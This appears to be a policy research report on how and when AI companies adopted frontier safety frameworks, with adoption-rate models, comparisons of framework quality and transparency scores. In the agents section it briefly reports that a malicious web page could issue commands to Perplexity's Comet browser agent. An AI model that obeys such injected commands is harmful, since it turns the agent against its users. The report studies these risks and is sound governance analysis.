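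DeepSeek's date is uncertain for a different reason. The company published a summary of what Yicai Global describes as an internal policy, and may have used the policy before then. But the committee that oversees the policy is new, which suggests the policy is fairly new too.

IBM and Samsung are harder to classify. According to METR, IBM summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counts neither company as having published a safety framework. Counting both would raise the share of signatories with a framework from 60% to 70%.

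*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies published frameworks following the Seoul summit. The summit may deserve less credit than this suggests, because three of the twelve (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had published their first versions before it began, although Google DeepMind's came out only days earlier.

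### The rush before Paris

Digital Watch's *Leading tech companies commit to responsible development of AI at Seoul AI Summit* names the sixteen original signatories. They are the best group for studying the effect of signing, because they all signed on the same day. The four later signatories may have signed because they already had a framework, as Magic did, so including them could make signing look more effective than it was.

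Thirteen of the sixteen signatories had no framework when they signed. Naver published one within a few months. None of the other twelve published one until February 2025, when six did so within about three weeks. METR's comparisons show the same jump, from three policies in the August 2024 edition to twelve in March 2025, though the first edition left out Naver and Magic.

The deadline must have affected when companies published, even though missing it carried no penalty. If each of the thirteen companies had the same chance of publishing in every month, and seven published within nine months, the probability that at least six of the seven would do so in the final month is less than one in 700,000. This and the other estimates in this section are our own, because no published study appears to have fitted diffusion models to these dates.

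The deadline may have changed when companies published frameworks without changing how many eventually will. Some of the six might have published later in 2025 anyway, and their publishing early would explain part of the stall after the Paris summit.

### The stall after Paris

METR's lists from March and December 2025 name the same twelve companies that had published frameworks, the same six signatories that had published nothing, and the same two that had published something else. The December list added no first-time publishers, but companies that already had frameworks kept revising theirs in the meantime. OpenAI replaced its "beta" with a second version, xAI finished its draft, and Google DeepMind reached version 3.0. By late 2026, METR listed nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026.

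The difficulty of writing a framework is unlikely to explain the stall. By December 2025 METR was offering example drafts, including one for developers whose models are not yet at the frontier, and help to any frontier developer that asked. A company could also adapt one of the twelve published policies. The remaining obstacles are the burden of following a framework and the embarrassment of failing to, and a template reduces neither.

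The hold-outs do not all seem to have the same reason for not publishing a framework. Inflection AI had largely stopped being a frontier developer before it signed. Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff in March 2024, and Inflection turned to selling software to businesses. 01.AI gave up training very large models in early 2025. These two companies have little reason to write a policy on severe risks from models they no longer plan to build. Excluding them raises the share of signatories with a framework from 60% to 67%. But MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute both released new models in 2025, so leaving model development doesn't explain why they have no framework.

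Zhipu, now called Z.ai, looks more like a slow adopter. Its chief executive signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. It was also one of the five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey. In August 2026 it delayed releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model, citing safety. A researcher at Concordia AI believed this was a first for a Chinese lab, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). The delay was short, since by late October Mistral was comparing its new model with GLM-5.3 as a leading open-weight model.

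A delay of that kind sets a company back, so it is better evidence of willingness than a statement would be. It also shows that a developer can manage some risks without publishing how. However, Future of Life Institute reviewers attributed much of Zhipu's grade to Chinese regulation, and one called the company's reliance on government guidance "complete passivity". A company that regards safety policy as the government's job might never publish its own.

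Mistral's public position is the least encouraging. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has said that warnings about extreme risks are often "distraction tactics". The previous section's cases suggest that help and reminders have little effect on a hold-out that rejects a standard's aim. Mistral is also still developing frontier models. In October 2026 it released its largest model yet and then published the weights, after what it described as red-teaming with security companies, partners and state authorities.

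Mistral may still have an unpublished framework. It signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. In the code's *Safety and Security Chapter*, providers of models with systemic risk commit to creating a safety framework, implementing it and notifying the EU's AI Office of it. So unless Mistral thinks that none of its models poses such a risk, it has either written a framework for regulators or fallen behind on a second promise. No public evidence shows which is true. If Mistral has sent a framework to the AI Office, it is still a laggard on publication, but it would be wrong to say it has no framework.

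### Slow adopters or never-adopters?

Of the thirteen original signatories that had no framework at the time of the Seoul summit, seven published one in the next nine months. The other six, IBM, Samsung, Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, published none in the ten months after that, up to METR's December 2025 list. This stall gives a rough test of models of the late-adopter tail, which is whether a model fitted to the first nine months can explain the next ten.

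Start with the model in which every firm has the same constant adoption rate. After nine months 6/13 of the firms were left, so the rate λ must satisfy

e^(−9λ) = 6/13,

which gives λ = 0.086, or a chance of about 8% a month. Each of the six then had a 42% chance of remaining without a framework for another ten months. The model predicts about 3.5 new frameworks among the six, and the chance of none is 0.42⁶, or about 0.6%.

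The power law lets firms adopt at different rates, so the firms left after nine months should be slower than average. With *a* = 1, the share left after *t* months is 1/(1 + *t*/*b*), and *b* must be 7.7 months to match the first nine months. The chance that a given hold-out stays out for the next ten months rises to 63%. The model predicts 2.2 new frameworks, with a 6% chance of none. A heavier tail fits better still, with a 15% chance of none at *a* = 0.5.

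The stall is more surprising in a contagion model, where the adoption rate rises with the share of developers that have already adopted. Ten of the sixteen developers had published frameworks by late February 2025, so the remaining six should have been publishing faster than before.

A model that assumes six firms will never adopt a framework fits the stall perfectly, because it predicts no new ones. This fit is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because we chose six after seeing how many firms had not published a framework. If the count had been five or seven, a model using that number would have fitted just as well.

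All of these models ignore the deadline, which the dates show mattered most. Each company may instead have a small chance of publishing in an ordinary month and a much larger one when a deadline arrives. Between the Seoul summit and the end of January 2025, the thirteen companies went a total of about 100 company-months without a framework and one of them published, a rate of about 1% a month. At that rate, the six hold-outs would be expected to publish about 0.6 frameworks over ten months, with a 55% chance of publishing none, so on this view the stall is a return to the ordinary rate.

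In the eight months between Anthropic's first policy and the Seoul summit, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs, while the other thirteen original signatories did not. That is a rate of about 1.7% a month, slightly higher than the 1% but still far below the 8% average that includes the February rush.

### What 2026 adds, and what each model predicts for 2028

Mistral and Zhipu still had not published a safety framework by 3 June 2026. Extending the data to that date lowers the probability that neither would have published one to about 0.2% under the constant-rate model, 4% under the power-law model and 50% under the model with a deadline. The ranking of the models stays the same.

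DeepSeek's publication in December is harder to use as evidence, because the company was never one of the sixteen signatories. It was still partly within the norm, since it and other Chinese firms had made promises at home that mirrored the Seoul commitments, according to a Carnegie article cited in METR's March 2025 list.

Pooling DeepSeek and Alibaba with the eight signatories that METR did not count as publishers gives ten companies. From late February 2025 to the latest evidence on each, they went a total of about 128 company-months without a framework, and one published. That is a rate of 0.8% a month, close to the rate in the quiet months before the Paris summit. But because only one company published, the 95% interval runs from 0.02% to 4.4%. The estimate is probably too high, since DeepSeek is easier to notice than the many non-signatories that have published nothing.

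The models' estimates differ much more for the future than for the past. None of the six hold-outs had a published framework in December 2025. The last column of this table gives the number that each model predicts will have one by December 2028.

| Model | New frameworks expected in the ten months after the rush (actual: 0) | Chance of none | Expected by December 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same constant rate (about 8% a month) | 3.5 | 0.6% | 5.7 of 6 |
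| Power law with *a* = 1 | 2.2 | 6% | 3.4 of 6 |
| Deadline effect, then 1% a month | 0.6 | 55% | 1.8 of 6 |
| Six never-adopters | 0 | 100% | 0 of 6 |

Fitting the first two models to all nineteen months, including the stall, changes their forecasts to 5.0 and 3.3. The spread remains wide.

The data come close to ruling out only the constant-rate model, which a casual forecaster would be most likely to use, by extending a line through the first seven adoptions. The power law is doubtful. The last two models are both credible, and choosing between them will take years. If six companies each have a 1% chance of publishing in any month, there is a 5% chance that none will have published by April 2029, 50 months after the rush. Until then, the fact that none had published would be only modest evidence that they never will.

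The forecast with a deadline effect assumes no new deadline. Six of the twelve companies without a framework at the start of February 2025 published one that month. If a second deadline led half of the remaining companies to publish, the forecast would rise from 1.8 to about 3.9. That is probably optimistic, because the remaining six did not publish in response to the first deadline. A law could set a deadline with a penalty, which might work better than the one set at Seoul.

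### How much the result depends on the counting

Thirteen companies are a tiny sample, and the test depends on which companies we count and which start date we use. The table shows the test repeated under four other sets of assumptions.

| Assumption | Hold-outs | Chance of none: constant rate | Chance of none: power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 6 | 0.6% | 6% |
| Clock starts in September 2023 | 6 | 4% | 16% |
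| Leave out Inflection | 5 | 0.8% | 8% |
| Count IBM and Samsung as publishers | 4 | 0.5% | 10% |
| Both of the previous two changes | 3 | 1.0% | 16% |

The choice of start date matters most. Counting from Seoul is reasonable because the sixteen companies made the promise there. But the idea was already public in September 2023, and adoption lags are normally measured from a norm's first appearance. Counting from that earlier date, nine of the fifteen signatories other than Anthropic took 17 months to publish, so the fitted rates are lower and a ten-month silence is less unusual. A researcher could therefore make the case that the hold-outs will never adopt look stronger just by starting at Seoul.

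These probabilities also assume that the companies decide independently, which they may not. If several are waiting for the same rival or regulator to act, the silence of six companies is weaker evidence than six independent decisions would be. They might also publish together, as the February group did.

Moonshot AI and the electronics company Xiaomi were not at Seoul and did not sign the commitments. Mistral's October 2026 comparisons of open-weight models include Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro. On an index of how well models find and fix software flaws, MiMo scored 56%, ahead of Mistral's own model at 51%, so at least some of the newcomers are serious developers.

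New developers can lower the share of adopters even as the number of adopters rises. Adding DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Xiaomi to the twenty signatories lowers the share with a published framework from 60% (12 of 20) to 54% (13 of 24), if neither Moonshot nor Xiaomi has published one. This was less of a problem for adoption curves of hybrid corn, because the land suitable for corn changed slowly, while the set of companies able to train a powerful model can change within a year.

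Newcomers also make the adoption lag harder to define. If a company trained its first capable model in 2026 and published a framework six months later, its lag would be about three years counted from September 2023, but only six months counted from when it first had a model that needed a framework. The second count would make it one of the fastest adopters on record. For such companies, it is more useful to record both lags and whether the framework came before or after the model's release.

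## How thorough are the frameworks of late adopters?

A developer counts as an adopter once it has published a safety framework, however vague. Two organisations have graded the frameworks, and both gave the highest grades to the two earliest adopters, Anthropic and OpenAI. Among the other companies, later frameworks are not clearly less thorough than earlier ones. Several leading developers have also weakened their promises, which makes it harder to say what standard late adopters should meet.

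### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, of the risk-management group SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from industries that have managed severe risks for decades, such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the company's decisions about them. One criterion, for example, is whether a company states the most risk it is willing to accept. A framework that never mentions the subject gets 0%, and one that partly addresses it gets 25%. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

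Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues chose an aspirational benchmark. But a company that copied, for each criterion, the best provision in any of the twelve frameworks would have scored 54%, three times the median.

Developers could improve most by copying each other in governance, where the median score was 20% and the best provisions combined would have earned 75%. Banks and nuclear operators already have board risk committees and internal auditors, so an AI company can borrow the idea. In risk analysis, even the best provisions combined would have earned only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet, in which case a late adopter has little to copy.

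### Does later mean thinner?

The table shows each company's adoption lag and score. The last column is a cruder measure. It shows how many of nine common elements, such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting development, METR found in each framework. The counts are this report's own, based on the December 2025 edition of METR's comparison.

| Developer | Lag in months | SaferAI score | METR's elements (of 9) |
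|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0 | 34% | 9 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 33% | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | 8 | 20% | 9 |
| Magic | About 10 | 11% | 7 |
| Naver | About 10 | 10% | 5 |
| G42 | 17 | 24% | 9 |
| Meta | 17 | 21% | 9 |
| Microsoft | 17 | 18% | 9 |
| Amazon | 17 | 18% | 8 |
| xAI | 17 | 16% | 6 |
| Cohere | 17 | 8% | 4 |
| Nvidia | 18 at most | 16% | 5 |

Later frameworks do tend to score lower, but only because of Anthropic and OpenAI. The rank correlation between lateness and a low score is 0.40, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that every later framework scored lower than every earlier one. With twelve companies, chance alone would produce a correlation that strong, in one direction or the other, about one time in five. Without Anthropic and OpenAI it falls to −0.09. (Both figures are our own.)

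The companies also differ in capability. Stelling and colleagues class Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as the leaders. Of these, the three that published before the Seoul summit average 29%, and Meta and xAI average about 19%. Among the other seven, the five that published last average 17%, compared with about 11% for Magic and Naver, which published in mid-2024. These groups are tiny, but their averages don't support the pattern that Delmas and Montes-Sancho concluded held for the climate programme, in which early adoption is thorough and late adoption symbolic.

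Anthropic and OpenAI may lead partly because they have had more practice. Stelling and colleagues scored the versions in force in 2025, by which time both companies had revised their frameworks. Eight of the other companies were apparently still using their first versions in December 2025. No one has scored the original 2023 texts on the same criteria, so it is unclear whether the early adopters' frameworks were more thorough from the start or became so through revision.

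G42's framework scored highest of the late group, at 24%, and Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped to write it. The score could mean that outside help makes a late framework more thorough, or that the scorers favoured a text their own organisation had helped to shape. The frameworks published in February 2025 scored between 8% and 24%, so they varied in thoroughness despite sharing a deadline.

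Some late adopters did best in particular areas. Amazon scored highest on protecting its models from theft, with nearly three pages on encryption and access. G42 was the only company with a dedicated management committee for risk. Companies outside the five leaders had the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leaders may have something to learn from the others, or that companies with less capable models may find it easy to make bold promises because nobody presses them to follow through.

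The scores cannot settle that question because they cover only documents, not conduct. A company with careful habits and a short policy would score badly. xAI got credit for promising to share test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. The scorers also checked whether a company had described a process, not whether the process was good, so a company could earn marks for a danger threshold set far too high. AI Lab Watch, a rating that also counts other evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas Stelling and colleagues scored Meta one point higher than Google DeepMind.

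### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute graded the frameworks of nine companies in its Summer 2026 index, using evidence up to 3 June. Seven specialists in AI research and governance, who could each weigh the evidence differently, judged each company against an absolute standard, and the institute averaged their grades. The individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the specialists disagreed.

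| Company | Published framework by June 2026 | Safety framework grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B− |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C |
| Meta | Yes | C− |
| xAI | Yes | D |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | No | D− |
| Alibaba | No | D− |
| DeepSeek | No | F |
| Mistral | No | F |

Among the five companies with a framework, those that adopted one earlier got better grades. SaferAI's scores put the five in nearly the same order, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the institute asked its panel about the same four areas that SaferAI used, and its index includes no late adopters from outside the leading group, such as G42 or Microsoft.

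At the bottom of the table, xAI's thin framework earned it a grade only one step above those of Zhipu and Alibaba, which had no framework. Chinese regulation cannot fully explain the grades of Zhipu and Alibaba, because DeepSeek operates under the same regulation but got an F.

The institute aims to publish two editions a year, and the previous winter edition came out in December 2025. Its next grades will be the first that can reflect DeepSeek's new policy.

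### What DeepSeek promised

DeepSeek had more examples to learn from than any earlier adopter, and its policy is more specific than several of theirs. According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), the published summary runs to 12 pages and covers four risk areas, from cyberattacks to loss of control. Stelling and colleagues looked for four similar areas in the twelve earlier frameworks and found that only Google DeepMind's covered them all.

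In each area, DeepSeek will ask what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The second question matters because, as Liu explains, DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to. Staff must then estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, and record how uncertain they are. They must also record how much the release would add to existing risk, by itself and cumulatively.

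The company then sorts the model into one of three tiers by comparing it with existing models. It does this separately for each risk area, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), so one model could be in the top tier for cyberattacks and the bottom tier for manipulation.

| Tier | Where the model stands in that risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
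|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Analysis against the company's red lines, strict safeguards, tests without server-side protection, and committee approval; the company must also consider a staged release |
| L3 | Level with or above the frontier | No release unless the analysis finds a safety margin below the red line and staff record it; committee approval |

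DeepSeek says it will not go ahead if the remaining risk is unacceptable. Its options include suspending the release, substituting another version or removing the dangerous capability, according to 魏 (2026), in *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线*.

The ethics committee that oversees the policy has at least seven members, including a chair and two deputies. Members come from teams such as management, safety, law and product. Yicai Global reports that the committee may invite outside experts when necessary. But the members are employees deciding whether their employer may release its main product, and some of them work on that product.

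DeepSeek also promised to publish a model card with every release, summarizing the test results and giving the reasons for the release. It will keep its record of an L3 model's safety margin internal. According to 程, the main things still to prove include the measurement of that margin and whether the company keeps up the tests without safeguards. Since DeepSeek published only a summary of its policy, outsiders cannot compare its decisions with the full version.

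DeepSeek, one of the latest adopters, has one of the more concrete frameworks on paper. As of 5 December 2026, the policy was two days old, and DeepSeek had not yet shown that it would hold back a model because of it.

### Thresholds that depend on other companies

DeepSeek's tiers are not tied to fixed levels of danger. Suppose a DeepSeek model scores 72 out of 100 on a test of hacking ability (the numbers here are invented).

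| Date | Strongest open-weight model | Frontier | Tier of a model scoring 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 70 | L3 |
| Six months later | 60 | 80 | L2 |
| A year later | 75 | 90 | L1 |

At the start of the year, DeepSeek could release the model's weights only with a documented safety margin. A year later, the model is just as good at hacking, but the most demanding checks, including the committee's approval and an analysis against the red lines, would no longer apply. The company would still have to assess the model and could still refuse to release it.

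Any company, even one with no safety framework, can cause this change by releasing a stronger open-weight model. A laggard developer can therefore loosen the rules of developers that have adopted the norm. DeepSeek may also loosen its own rule. If its models count towards the comparison, each L2 model it releases raises the threshold, and any slightly weaker model becomes L1. The rule gets stricter only if other open-weight developers hold back while DeepSeek's models improve.

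The argument for such a rule is that a new release adds little danger when anyone can already download an equally capable model. An attacker who has one strong hacking model gains little from a second. That is reasonable for a single release, but it assumes the two models are interchangeable, and the new one may be cheaper to run or have trained refusals that are easier to remove. The argument also treats the earlier release as the baseline, even if that release was a mistake. DeepSeek's requirement to record cumulative as well as added risk could catch some of these cases, if the company acts on what it records.

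Several earlier adopters also measure risk relative to their competitors. Meta's most serious threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a Meta model might not meet it if a rival's model already has the same ability. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify a deployment by how little risk it adds relative to competitors. Similarly, an example framework by METR (2025) waives one of its security requirements for models weaker than an open-weight model already on the market, because a thief would gain little from stealing them.

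Stelling and colleagues warn that these clauses link companies' standards, so that when one company lowers its safeguards, the others have a lower baseline to meet. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has made the opposite case, pointing out that a company with fixed thresholds could fall behind competitors that take fewer precautions. Both are right about the incentives, so a company may prefer relative thresholds even if all companies would be safer with fixed ones.

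### Leaders that weakened their own pledges

Some promises that late adopters might have copied no longer exist. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if it could not make a model safe from the third version of its framework. By June, according to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned such pledges, and some companies had made a pause depend on what competitors did. The institute's reviewers said that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

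Anthropic explained its change at length. In connection with the change, Stelling and colleagues mention the argument that overly rigid commitments can distort a company's assessment of risk, presumably because a company that must stop when it finds a danger has a reason not to find it. The previous version of Anthropic's framework had already allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor built an equally dangerous model without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk "would be small" in that case. It promised to acknowledge the overall danger and to press the U.S. government for regulation.

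In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of a joint slowdown or pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support one. The condition was that well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms everyone could verify. The Future of Life Institute objects that no company has promised to move first and the proposals don't define what would start or end a pause.

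The companies' reasoning has some force, because if one developer stops while the rest continue, the world may be little safer and the developer that stopped may lose its influence. But if every developer reasons this way, none of them will stop. A laggard developer makes the problem worse by giving the others a reason to keep going.

Stelling and colleagues found no clear explanation for changes at two other companies. In its February 2025 draft, xAI set specific capability thresholds and promised to have outsiders test its safeguards. The final version, released in August, contained neither. Grok 4, which xAI released between the two versions, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

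Google DeepMind made its framework broader but less precise. It added risks from manipulation and from models pursuing goals of their own. An earlier version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of a dangerous acceleration in AI research, while the new one refers to "historical rates" without a number. The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may simplify a document while improving its private practices, but without a published reason, outsiders cannot tell whether it has.

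Companies' practices can also become stricter while their written pledges weaken. Liu reports that OpenAI said on 18 November 2026 that it had paused the training of internal models to meet its safety standards. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic has postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. He wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff to projects such as alignment.

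### Catching up with a moving standard

A late adopter can close the gap with the leaders without improving at all. The median framework scored 16 points below Anthropic's in SaferAI's study. If Anthropic's score fell from 34% to 25%, the gap would shrink to seven points, though no other company had added a word. (Anthropic's real score may have changed, since Stelling and colleagues assessed its May 2025 version, which still included the pause commitment.)

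An adoption curve would also record the same event whether Mistral copied Anthropic's May 2025 framework or its current one, even though their promises differ. Mistral would have a stronger pledge to pause than Anthropic does now if it copied the older framework. Copying the current one would match the industry's best-graded company, but Mistral would be promising less about pausing than Anthropic did in 2025.

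Comparing every framework with a fixed list avoids this problem, and Stelling and colleagues say they keep their method unchanged over time for this reason. But a fixed list can become outdated as the risks change. Anthropic now plans to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), and Amodei said the wait could grow. A developer that copied every framework provision from 2025 could still lack an equivalent rule.

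## Do smaller and open-weight developers report on safety and accept outside tests?

Some do, and a developer can report early even if it adopts a safety framework late. METR does not count IBM as having published a framework, yet IBM has the highest score ever given in the main index of AI companies' transparency. xAI has published a framework but shares the lowest score in the index's 2025 edition.

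### The transparency index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used 100 yes-or-no indicators to score 13 companies on what they disclose about their main foundation model, a large model that others can build on. Of these indicators, 34 cover what went into the model (such as training data and computing power), 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use after release. Two researchers scored every company on every indicator and agreed 89% of the time before discussing their differences.

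The average was 40.7 out of 100. IBM scored 95, followed by Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), two smaller companies that sell models to businesses. Mistral (18), xAI (14) and the image generator Midjourney (14) scored lowest.

A company can score high without being safe or disclosing much about safety, because disclosing how much water the training used earns one point, the same as naming the outside experts who tested the model for risks. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their model's capabilities, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability results help sell a model, while risk results could invite lawsuits. Alibaba, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI earned none of the five points on risks.

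The five companies whose main model had open weights averaged 50, and the eight others averaged 35 (both calculated here). The open group's lead depends on IBM and AI21 Labs, which averaged about 81, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta averaged about 30. The median open developer scored 32, below the closed median of 37. Mistral counts as closed here because its main model at the time, Medium 3, was closed, although it also releases open-weight models.

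### Did reporting get worse?

The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Much of the drop in 2025 comes from changes in the index. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new indicators, adapted 36 from old ones and kept nine unchanged. Several became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for any clear description of its model's capabilities, but in 2025 it had to list the ones it had specifically trained for.

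The companies changed too. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were not in the 2024 edition, and they averaged 22 in 2025. The other nine averaged 49. Seven of those nine scored lower than in 2024, but IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16. Leaving out AI21 Labs, whose score fell slightly, the other eight lost about six points on average, compared with 17 in the headline figures. (These averages are also our own.)

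Companies can stop reporting when they release a new model, and some did become more secretive. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much computing power and energy its training used. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and it published no technical report for Llama 4. Mistral's fell from 55 to 18, partly because its main 2025 model, unlike its main 2024 model, did not have open weights.

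In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the researchers contacted prepared a report on themselves. In 2025, only seven of 23 did. Zhipu did not reply, and 01.AI, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined. One company said its team was too busy. The researchers themselves compiled reports for six companies they considered too important to omit.

Those six averaged 25, while the seven that prepared their own reports averaged 54. Secretive companies are probably less willing to prepare a report, but preparing one also raises a company's score, because the company can use it to publish new information. A low score may therefore mean that a company refused to disclose something, or only that it didn't prepare a report.

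### What open-weight developers write about their models

Most open-weight developers publish their models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing them. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models there on 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card, 376 had fields specifically about safety, and 106 had a policy on acceptable use.

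Chae and colleagues counted the words in each card linked to 12 kinds of risk in guidance from NIST, the U.S. standards agency. Cards from Meta and Google contained many of these words, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. Cards from the same developer tended to use similar wording. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in keyword counts (R² below 0.01), so heavy use does not seem to lead developers to write more about safety.

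The keyword method is crude. The list for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks includes every word that begins with "capabilit", so a card that mentions its model's capabilities counts as addressing weapons. The count of 256 models in that category is therefore weak evidence of how many developers considered the danger. The resemblance between one developer's cards is a more reliable finding, but it may show only that the developer reuses a template. Chae and colleagues also found that developers often warn of harmful output in their safety sections without explaining what they tested.

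*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) checks the documents for particular safeguards instead of counting words. It covers the most popular model or model family from each of the ten organisations with the most downloads among those that released a foundation model in 2025.

| Safeguard | What it involves | Models whose documents mention it |
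|---|---|---|
| Safety curation of data | Keeping harmful material out of training | 6 of 10 |
| Tamper-resistant training | Making safeguards hard to remove with further training | 0 |
| Tampering tests | Removing safeguards on purpose to see what the model can then do | 1 (OpenAI's gpt-oss) |
| Staged release | Giving limited access before releasing the weights | 0 |
| Provenance methods | Making a model and its modified copies identifiable | 0 |

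Casper and colleagues stress that a developer may use a safeguard without mentioning it. They also counted mentions of any length, and the documents for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 contain at most three sentences on data curation.

The lack of tamper-resistant training is poor evidence that these developers are laggards, because even the best existing methods have failed in independent tests after several hundred steps of hostile training. Whether a developer runs tampering tests is a fairer measure of lateness. OpenAI published a paper on such tests, so the other nine developers could have done something similar, perhaps on a smaller scale.

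Of the ten organisations, all five American ones mentioned data curation, but only one of the five Asian ones did (Alibaba). DeepSeek, Zhipu, the South Korean company LG and a Chinese university group did not. If region made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about 5% of the time, by our calculation. This suggests a regional difference, but a single extra sentence in one technical report would have changed the result.

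### Agents built on other companies' models

Many companies build agents instead of training their own large models. Agents are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human involvement, such as filling in forms on websites. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025.

A search for eight kinds of safety information about each of 30 agents, or 240 items in all, found nothing public for 135 items. The developers of 25 agents had disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and 23 agents had no public information about third-party testing. Only Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex had documented third-party tests. Claude Code, another Anthropic product, was the only agent with information of all eight kinds, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had only one kind each.

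Most of the agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which may already have been through outside tests. But an agent can be dangerous in ways that its model is not, because it also has tools, a memory and access to other people's websites. In 2025 security researchers found that a malicious web page could give commands to Comet, Perplexity's browser agent. Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation of Comet itself.

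Selling to businesses does not reliably lead to more disclosure about safety. The three most open companies in the transparency index all sell mainly to businesses, but business agents lacked 66% of the safety information, compared with 44% for chat agents. Developers of business agents tend to treat safety as a matter of data security and legal compliance. Some publish several security certificates but no test of what the agent might do.

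### Who lets outsiders test?

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including one to let outsiders attack their models in search of flaws. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 signatories on 30 indicators, based on what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

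Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let the U.S. government's AI Safety Institute test their models, and only their published red-teaming covered every risk named in the commitments. Eight of the 16 companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%. This resembles the climate programme in which early joiners appeared to do more than late ones. But six of the seven July signatories are large or well-funded companies that also belong to the Frontier Model Forum. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September average. The six may therefore have scored higher because of their resources or shared work in the Forum rather than because they signed early.

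More recent evidence is similar. In the transparency index, five of the 13 companies named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute grades companies on risk assessment, a category that covers both their own tests and outside ones. In its summer 2026 index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. The four companies without a published framework, Zhipu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, all got an F. Mistral reported red-teaming with outside partners in October, too late to count.

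Audits of whether a company follows its own framework appear to be rarer than tests of its models. The Future of Life Institute lists achievements for each of the nine companies, and only Anthropic's include a commitment to third-party audits. The institute recommends an independent audit to Google DeepMind and auditing mechanisms to Meta.

The developer usually chooses the testers, decides what access they get and pays any it hires. Companies get credit in the transparency index for naming their contractors but not for disclosing the fees, and Wan and colleagues note that it is uncertain how independent such testers are. A government institute doesn't rely on the developer for business but still needs its cooperation. Researchers without a contract can find it expensive to test a model that runs only on a company's servers. Five of the 13 companies (Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta and Writer)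 disclosed how outsiders can apply for free use.

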